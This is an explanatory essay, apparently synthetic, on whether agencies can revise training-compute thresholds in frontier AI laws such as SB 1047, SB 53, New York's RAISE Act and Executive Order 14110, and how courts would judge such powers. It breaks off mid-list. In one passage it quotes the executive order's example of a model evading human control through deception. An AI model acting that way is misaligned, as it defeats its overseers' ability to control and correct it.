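# Agency Power to Update Compute Thresholds for Frontier AI Models

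## Why compute thresholds need revising, and who can revise them

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to an artificial intelligence model. Lawmakers use these thresholds to separate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, from the far more numerous ordinary models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 of 2025 sets one of 10^26. A developer who trains a model with more computation than the threshold may have to report to a government, test the model for dangerous abilities or publish a safety plan. These thresholds become outdated quickly because developers train larger models every year and also learn to train them with less computation. Whether an agency can revise them or the legislature must do so itself is a question of constitutional law as much as technology policy.

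### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

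A developer can work out the figure before training starts. For the networks behind today's language models a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

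Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Compute is a usable stand-in because a model's prediction error, called loss, falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern known as the scaling laws. Compute predicts particular abilities less reliably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and providing a way to update it.

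Compute thresholds have weaknesses even before they become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a companion paper, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, while the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Outsiders have to guess how much compute a developer used. When Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, infers a language model's training compute from its test scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An agency that wants to know which models exceed a threshold therefore depends on developers to report their compute.

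### How a fixed number goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Other developers later reach the compute levels that the leading developers reached first. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it could not rule out. Its list runs only to about the middle of 2025.

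The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is growing too. The first that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with the 2030 figure falling to 61 if investment stalls and rising to 528 if it booms. These counts leave out variants built on the same training run and models too obscure to enter Epoch's database, so a law that treated each variant as a separate model would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately forecasts a total of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

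A fixed threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to catch as algorithms and data improve. Developers can reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a new model can match an older, regulated one and still fall below the threshold. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The datasets are small, and one critic argued that an earlier estimate of Ho's could be as much as nine times too fast.

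*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates a slower rate, based on an experiment that trained small models with the methods and public datasets typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for the same test results by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44 over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year. The experiment stopped at 10^19 FLOP and left out everything after pretraining, where much of the recent progress has come from.

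As an illustration, suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor r each year. After t years a developer needs 10^26 / r^t. Over three years the rates above give:

| Yearly gain (r) | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Patel and Han's experiment | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | Lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
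| 10 | Ho's best guess | 10^23 FLOP |
| 50 | Top of Ho's interval | 8 × 10^20 FLOP |

The estimates vary too widely for a statute to set a reliable schedule of future thresholds, but even at the slowest rate, the compute requirement falls tenfold in under four years. The pace may also have changed since these estimates were made. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute and better methods can both lower loss, so that figure does not translate directly into a new efficiency rate.

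Two techniques get around a compute threshold more directly. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Ho, kept 97% of its parent model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. The other technique is to use more compute when the model answers a question, so that it can reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to an increase of about 0.7 orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, or roughly five times as much. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, though in practice many methods stop helping well before that point. Ord also sees no easy fix, because a threshold that included inference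 compute would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

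These failures call for opposite corrections. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. *The Closing Window*, which is about catastrophic danger, concludes that the threshold must come down as efficiency improves, and that governing by compute will stop working once training becomes cheap enough. Raising the threshold suits a law meant to cover only the few leading developers, while lowering it suits a law meant to cover every model past a certain level of danger. If the statute doesn't say which aim it has, an agency that updates the threshold is choosing the aim itself. That matters in court because, under federal law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

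### The supercomputer precedent

The US government has repeatedly raised a similar threshold before. In the 1990s the Commerce Department required licences to export powerful computers and measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the Clinton administration set the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia at 7,000 MTOPS. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that limit, and the White House raised it to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, 27 times the 1996 figure.

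Congress kept some control over the timing. A 1997 defence law required exporters to notify the government of sales above a separate MTOPS level. The President could raise that level, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Even with a higher limit, a buyer could link many machines that each fell below it, because MTOPS measured only a single machine. Congress's audit office reported in December 2000 that this made the controls ineffective. Commerce replaced MTOPS with a different formula in 2006.

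Training compute could go the same way, and some in the industry are already discussing another measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Within two weeks, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. No replacement for compute has been agreed, so an agency that can change only the number may have too little power, but one that can also change the measure has much more to decide.

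### Who can change the number

A threshold can sit in a statutory definition, which the legislature writes into the law, or in a regulatory definition, which an agency issues under power that a law gives it. Legislatures have arranged the power to revise in three ways:

- The legislature keeps the number. It stays in the statute until lawmakers pass a new bill.
- An agency may change the number, and the change binds developers. The European Commission has such a power over the EU threshold, and a California agency would have had one under SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.
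- An agency may only recommend a change, as under SB 53. The old number applies until the legislature acts.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares putting the definition in a statute with leaving it to an agency. Agencies can change a rule more quickly than a legislature can amend a law, and they can build expertise that legislators lack. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and stands up better in court, because several arguments that can defeat a regulation can't be used against a statute. The paper notes that Congress often combines the two by writing a broad definition into the statute and having an agency issue and update a detailed one. Limiting an agency to recommending changes raises little constitutional difficulty, but the threshold then changes only as fast as the legislature acts.

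Agencies are not always fast either. A federal agency normally changes a binding rule through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, invites written comments from the public, considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later, and opponents can then sue. In 2009, Congress's audit office examined sixteen federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Changing one number should be quicker than writing a whole rule. Still, at Ho's central rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10,000 in four years.

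Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline, allowing an interim rule that takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments, or replacing the general procedure with a simpler one. It did the last of these in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Rules under that act are exempt from the usual procedure and generally need only a comment period of at least 30 days.

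### Executive Order 14110

The American template for an agency that sets and updates the threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order first broadly defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

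A developer could argue for months about whether a model fitted that description. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions under which a model or computing cluster had to be reported to the government. Until Commerce did so, the interim triggers were 10^26 operations for models in general, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second for data centres. Commerce was free to choose entirely different conditions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts this with SB 1047, under which the agency could have adjusted only the compute figures inside a fixed definition.

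Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act. On 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, Commerce proposed a rule under the part of the act that lets the President collect information from industry. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the interim one for general models. Comments closed a month later. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Caputo (2025) recounts in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and Commerce never made a binding change to the interim thresholds.

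The order also did not test whether Congress may give an agency such a power, because a president cannot delegate Congress's authority and can only direct agencies to use authority they already have. The Supreme Court set that limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it blocked Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills and held that presidential power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. A developer who wanted to contest Commerce's technical conditions would therefore have had to challenge the order's basis in the Defense Production Act. It could have argued that Congress, in a law about industrial capacity for defence, never authorised regular reports on AI training, or that Congress authorised them in terms so loose that it gave away its own power to make law.

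## State laws: from binding agency updates to recommendations

Unlike a president, a state legislature has its own lawmaking power, which it can delegate to an agency. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, under which an agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, but the governor vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that fix the threshold at 10^26 operations and give an agency only an advisory role.

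### How SB 1047's definition changed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of covered models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year.

The May 2024 version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with that much compute in 2024. As training methods improved, this performance clause would have extended the law to smaller training runs without a vote or a regulation. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and the bill didn't name the benchmarks. The clause would also have covered cheaper models every year.

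By June the bill no longer contained the clause. It now covered a new model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), proposed that a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, reset the compute threshold starting in 2027. The committee saw possible reasons to lower it if 10^25 models became dangerous, or to raise it if 10^26 models proved harmless.

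The committee was more worried about a separate threshold for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result. Below that amount, the original developer stayed responsible. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of that training. A small amount of fine-tuning by someone else might therefore make a safe model unsafe while the original developer was still responsible for it.

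In August legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gave the power to the Government Operations Agency, which already existed. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the agency had to issue regulations updating both compute numbers. The definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct by a model, or something comparably grave. The agency had to take into account:

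- the compute used to train covered models that had been identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

The June proposal had targeted models posing the "greatest risk", which would have let the agency keep raising the threshold to follow the few leading models. The final wording was "significant risk", which any number of models can pose, so the agency had a reason to lower the threshold as dangerous abilities came to require less compute. However, the factor about compute was limited to covered models, so evidence about a dangerous model below the threshold would have had to come from the scientific literature or public comments.

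No regulation could have taken effect until a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approved it. The governor and legislative leaders would have appointed the members, none of whom could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. If the agency had missed its deadline or the board had refused approval, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force.

### What the $100 million floor did to the power

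The agency could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the cost floor, and a new model had to meet both to be covered. The committee presented this as a reassurance to smaller companies. It also left the agency much less room to lower the compute threshold than to raise it.

If T is the agency's compute number and p is the market price of one operation, a model's training compute had to exceed both T and the amount that $100 million could buy:

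effective threshold = max(T, $100 million / p)

As an illustration, take a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. One hour buys 1.44 × 10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations then costs about $139 million, and one of 10^25 costs about $14 million. Had the agency lowered its number to 10^25 to match the EU, the effective threshold would have fallen only to 7.2 × 10^25, the amount of compute that costs $100 million. At other rental prices the floor works out as follows:

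| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $28 million | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $14 million | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $7 million | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.20 | $1.4 million | $14 million | 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

Once this chip's price fell below $1.44 an hour, the law would no longer have covered a model trained with 10^26 operations, whatever compute threshold the agency chose. The cost floor would also have risen each year with California's consumer prices, so such a model would have fallen further below it as compute got cheaper.

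Better algorithms would have widened the gap. On Ho's central estimate, a developer could use 10^23 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations three years earlier, at a cost of about $139,000 at $2 an hour. Even if the agency had concluded that such a model was dangerous, it would have had no power to cover it.

The final text also set a $10 million floor for fine-tuning that was not in the California Legislature's July 2024 version. In the $2 example, that sum buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so the agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold only to about a quarter of 3 × 10^25. That cut would have been far too small to address the committee's worry about a few hundred thousand tokens.

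### How SB 53 lost its updating power

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", although the bill provided for yearly updates. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The bill dealt mainly with publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents.

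SB 53 also originally included a binding updating power. A July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes a version that initially defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation. This power was broader than the one in SB 1047 because the Attorney General could have replaced compute with another measure. It also had a clearer limit, since the definition had to remain restricted to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

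According to Wiener, the expert group had recommended letting the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope. Legislators still removed that power in September. The committee's September analysis lists the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month.

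Under the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology recommends whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced ones. The department must consider:

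- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

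These instructions suggest a threshold that rises as the frontier advances. SB 1047 directed its agency to cover models that posed a significant risk, whereas SB 53 directs the department to identify well-funded developers at the frontier. A model that has dangerous abilities but was inexpensive to train fits poorly with SB 53's aims, though the department can still raise the problem in its report.

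The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited public input by 1 June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. In August 2026, the state's online tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to giving an agency real influence over the definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewritten act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts the 10^26 threshold in the statute. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,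 calls this broad rulemaking authority and contrasts it with California's law.

The power is broad, but it almost certainly does not let the office replace 10^26 with another number. A rule that lowered the threshold to 10^25 would contradict the statute it was meant to implement. The act expressly lets the office consider additional requirements for reporting and publication, but has no similar wording about definitions. It also requires the office to include any "recommended updates to this article" in a yearly report starting in 2028, which would be an odd way to handle the threshold if the office could change it alone.

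The office has a better case for deciding how developers count training compute. Under the act, training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. The model crosses the act's threshold only if the practice answers count, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. A rule on this question would change which models the act covers without changing the statutory threshold.

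Illinois gave its agency less authority. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same 10^26 threshold and the same wording on what to count. It has no general rulemaking clause for the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law. The agency must issue a report, with any recommended updates to the act, by 1 January 2029 and every year after that.

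### Would a binding power survive under a state constitution?

The federal nondelegation doctrine limits how much legislative power Congress may delegate. It does not govern state legislatures, so a developer challenging a state agency's threshold on nondelegation grounds would have to rely on the state's constitution.

The California Supreme Court explained in *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017) that a delegation is unconstitutional only if the legislature leaves fundamental policy to someone else or fails to give adequate direction for carrying out its policy. The court upheld a law that let a mediator set the terms of a contract between a farm employer and a union. The legislature had chosen the policy and listed factors for the mediator to consider, and the parties could seek review from a state board and the courts.

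The court had been just as permissive in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). A proposed ordinance would have required the city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Alhambra would have had no control over those future salaries, but the court allowed the measure because Alhambra itself had chosen the policy of equal pay and Los Angeles had an incentive not to overpay its firefighters. The case shows that a practical safeguard against arbitrary decisions can matter as much as a detailed standard.

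In *Clean Air Constituency v. California State Air Resources Board* (1974), the court held that the board had exceeded its authority when, because of the energy crisis, it postponed a programme to fit pollution controls to older cars. Legislators had given the board power to deal with air pollution, but the choice between cleaner air and fuel supplies was a fundamental one for them to make.

A lawyer defending SB 1047's updating power would start with how much the legislature had already decided. The bill set out the harms, the developers' duties and the penalties. It also provided a starting number, a purpose for changing it, and factors similar in kind to those in *Gerawan*. The agency would have had to hold a public comment period and get the board's approval, and developers could have challenged the result in court. The $100 million floor weakened the power in practice, but it also helps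 the defense because it kept the agency from extending the law to small companies.

The best argument against the power is that deciding whom to regulate is itself fundamental policy. Lowering a threshold by a factor of ten can extend a law from a few companies to dozens. The bill didn't define how much risk was "significant" or which factor took priority when they conflicted. In 2024, for example, the EU's threshold was a reason to choose 10^25, while the 10^26 in Executive Order 14110 was a reason to leave the number unchanged. The bill also set no upper limit, so an agency could have suspended most of the law by raising the threshold to 10^30.

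The power would probably have survived. California courts rarely strike down a statute on this ground, and SB 1047 gave more guidance than the court had required in *Kugler*. A particular regulation would have been easier to challenge. If the agency had raised the threshold mainly to help California's AI industry, a challenger could have argued from *Clean Air Constituency* that the legislature had authorised the agency to judge risk, not to trade safety for growth.

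SB 1047 would have survived a loss in court. The bill was severable, meaning that the rest would stand if a court struck down one part, and its threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied until the agency adopted a valid regulation.

New York courts scrutinize how an agency uses a general power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions that the Public Health Council had issued under its broad authority over public health. The council had written exemptions based on economic and social concerns, and had acted without legislative guidance on an issue where lawmakers had repeatedly failed to agree. The court also thought the rules required little special health expertise. A new compute threshold issued under the RAISE Act's general clause would invite the same objection, and would also contradict the Act's text. A rule on how to count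 reinforcement learning would be safer, because it is technical and fills a gap in a definition that legislators wrote.

Under *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), an Illinois statute that delegates power to an agency must identify the persons and activities potentially subject to regulation, the harm the legislature wants to prevent and the general means available to the agency. A statute that let an agency choose any threshold for any AI model might not meet the first requirement. One that named developers of general-purpose models and set the lowest threshold the agency could choose would be much more likely to meet it.

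A power to recommend avoids these problems because a recommendation doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The legislature decides by voting on a bill, and it can ignore the report.

Requiring legislators to act on a recommendation can delay an update. If California's Department of Technology recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators take it up immediately, they can pass a bill by September, and the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A regulation also takes time, since California agencies must allow at least 45 days for comment and then send the rule to the state's Office of Administrative Law for review. But an agency with a statutory deadline has to complete the update, while a legislature doesn't have to act on a recommendation.

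In Illinois, the first recommendation may arrive two and a half years after the law was signed. Over that period, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold at Patel and Han's rate, or about 300-fold at Ho's.

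## Would a federal updating power survive in court?

A federal updating power would have to satisfy the US Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for giving that power away, both times in 1935, so a carefully drafted power to revise a compute threshold would very probably survive. The agency is more likely to lose on the narrower ground that the statute never gave it the particular power it used.

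### The nondelegation challenge

A developer that wanted to strike down the power itself would argue from three premises:

1. Deciding whom a law regulates is a legislative choice.
2. The statute gives the agency no adequate guide for making that choice.
3. Frontier AI matters so much to the economy and to security that Congress must give more guidance than usual.

Courts judge this kind of challenge by the intelligible principle test, which dates from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress may give an agency discretion if it also sets a principle that the agency must follow. The leading restatement is *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Courts and the public must also be able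 to tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must provide more guidance when it gives an agency more power.

The case was about a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay a share of their revenue into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets that share every quarter. The share was 25.2% in early 2022. The statute sets no rate or cap and tells the FCC only to collect what is "sufficient". The majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. To illustrate the maximum, Kagan wrote that if you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, you would not think the friend had followed your instructions.

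The first premise is weaker than it sounds, because agencies already make many decisions about whom a law covers. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, exposing its makers to criminal penalties. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said that Congress need give an agency hardly any direction on a narrow technical question, such as which rural grain stores count as "country elevators" and are therefore exempt from a pollution rule. An agency that lowers a compute threshold similarly extends existing duties to more developers.

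A law that lets an agency choose must still give it a goal. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of that duty to about half a million people convicted before the law passed. Four Supreme Court justices upheld the power because they read it as an order to register all of these people as soon as feasible. Justice Kagan, writing for the four, conceded that "we would face a nondelegation question" if the Attorney General had been free to decide whether to register them and to change policy for any reason. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but did not join her opinion.

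Whether the second premise holds depends on how Congress drafts the statute. The statute in *Consumers' Research* describes the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must set periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine its programme as it pleased. The majority answered that an instruction to evolve is itself a direction, and a nearly inevitable one, because a programme that promised a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The criteria for choosing services stayed fixed as the services changed. A service had to be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

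This is the closest precedent for a compute threshold. Congress would fix the reason for covering a model, and the agency would update the threshold as training methods improve. The match is imperfect because the FCC can count how many households subscribe to a service, but an agency would have no such measure of the "significant risk" that SB 1047 named.

The majority also treated the matters that the FCC "shall consider" as conditions that every service must meet. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that courts normally require an agency only to weigh such factors. If judges applied the majority's reading to a threshold statute, a list of factors meant as advice could become requirements, some of which might conflict.

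The third premise has some merit, but how much depends on what duties the threshold triggers. A threshold for sending a report to the Commerce Department resembles the definition of a country elevator. A threshold for needing a licence to train a model could shape the whole industry, so Congress would have to give much more guidance, though the standard is still not demanding. In *Whitman*, the Court upheld a power to set air quality limits for the entire country at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A statute that names the harms it is meant to prevent gives about as much direction.

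### How it would fare under Gorsuch's test

Some justices want a stricter rule. In a dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, Gorsuch (2019) argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself. In his view, Congress may let the executive fill in details, find facts that trigger a rule already in the statute, or act in areas where the president has his own constitutional powers, such as foreign affairs. Gorsuch would ask whether the executive's only task is to find facts, whether the statute lists those facts and the criteria for judging them, and whether Congress made the policy judgment.

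In *Consumers' Research*, Gorsuch dissented again, this time with Thomas and Alito. He argued that the carriers' payments were a tax, so Congress had to set a rate or at least a cap, and he noted that the share had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37%. He contrasted this with the tariff in *Hampton*, where Congress had set the duty on barium dioxide at four cents a pound and let the president adjust it by up to 50% after finding that production costs differed between the United States and a competing country.

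A threshold built like that tariff would probably satisfy Gorsuch, but an agency would soon reach the limit of how far it could adjust the number. Suppose Congress set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the agency move it by up to 50%, so that it could go no lower than 5 × 10^25. The compute needed for a given ability halves in about 13 months at Patel and Han's rate of efficiency gain and in under four months at Ho's central rate, so an agency keeping pace would reach the lower limit in that time. A lower limit of one tenth of the original number would last about three and a half years at the slower rate and one year at the faster.

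Congress could instead order the agency to lower the threshold whenever it finds that a model below the threshold gives non-experts substantial help in making a biological weapon. The agency would find a fact, and Congress would already have decided what follows from it. An instruction to cover models that pose a "significant risk" is harder to defend on this view, because the agency would decide how much danger the public should accept. A purely advisory role like the one in California's SB 53 is safe. Gorsuch wrote that Congress can ask agencies or other experts "to study and recommend legislative language".

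The stricter test does not have a majority. Roberts joined the *Gundy* dissent but voted with the majority in *Consumers' Research*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who took no part in *Gundy*, wrote separately in 2025 to defend the existing test, partly because the major questions doctrine and the end of judicial deference already restrain agencies. He was more worried about independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will. Giving the power to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, would avoid that problem.

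### Loper Bright and the limits of an express power

For forty years, a court that found a statute unclear had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this rule, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In her dissent, Justice Kagan gave the rules for AI development as an example of what courts would now largely control.

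*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today a court would compare the two definitions and choose the better one.

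Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. A court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that power and gave good reasons. A statute that expressly lets an agency revise the compute threshold by regulation is therefore much safer than one that only implies the power.

Suppose Congress enacted the performance clause from the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which would have covered any model expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose also that in 2027 an agency announced that 1.5 × 10^25 operations was now enough to match that performance. If the statute did not authorize any agency to set the number, a developer could challenge the announcement, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's reading.

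An express power also covers only what its wording grants, so an agency authorized to change the threshold number is not necessarily authorized to decide which operations count towards it.

The verb Congress uses to grant the power can also matter. In *MCI Telecommunications v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" requirements allowed only moderate changes. It relied on that reading again in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when it blocked the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. An agency that may "modify" a compute threshold could have trouble cutting it a thousandfold, the cut Ho's central rate would imply after three years.

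### Major questions after Learning Resources

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim certain powers of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation away from coal. The doctrine affects only how judges read a statute, so Congress can satisfy it by granting the power clearly.

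How much support the doctrine has is less certain since *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the Court decided on 20 February 2026. President Donald Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. By six votes to three, the Court held that the law did not authorise tariffs, but the six disagreed about why:

- Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine as well as the words of the law.
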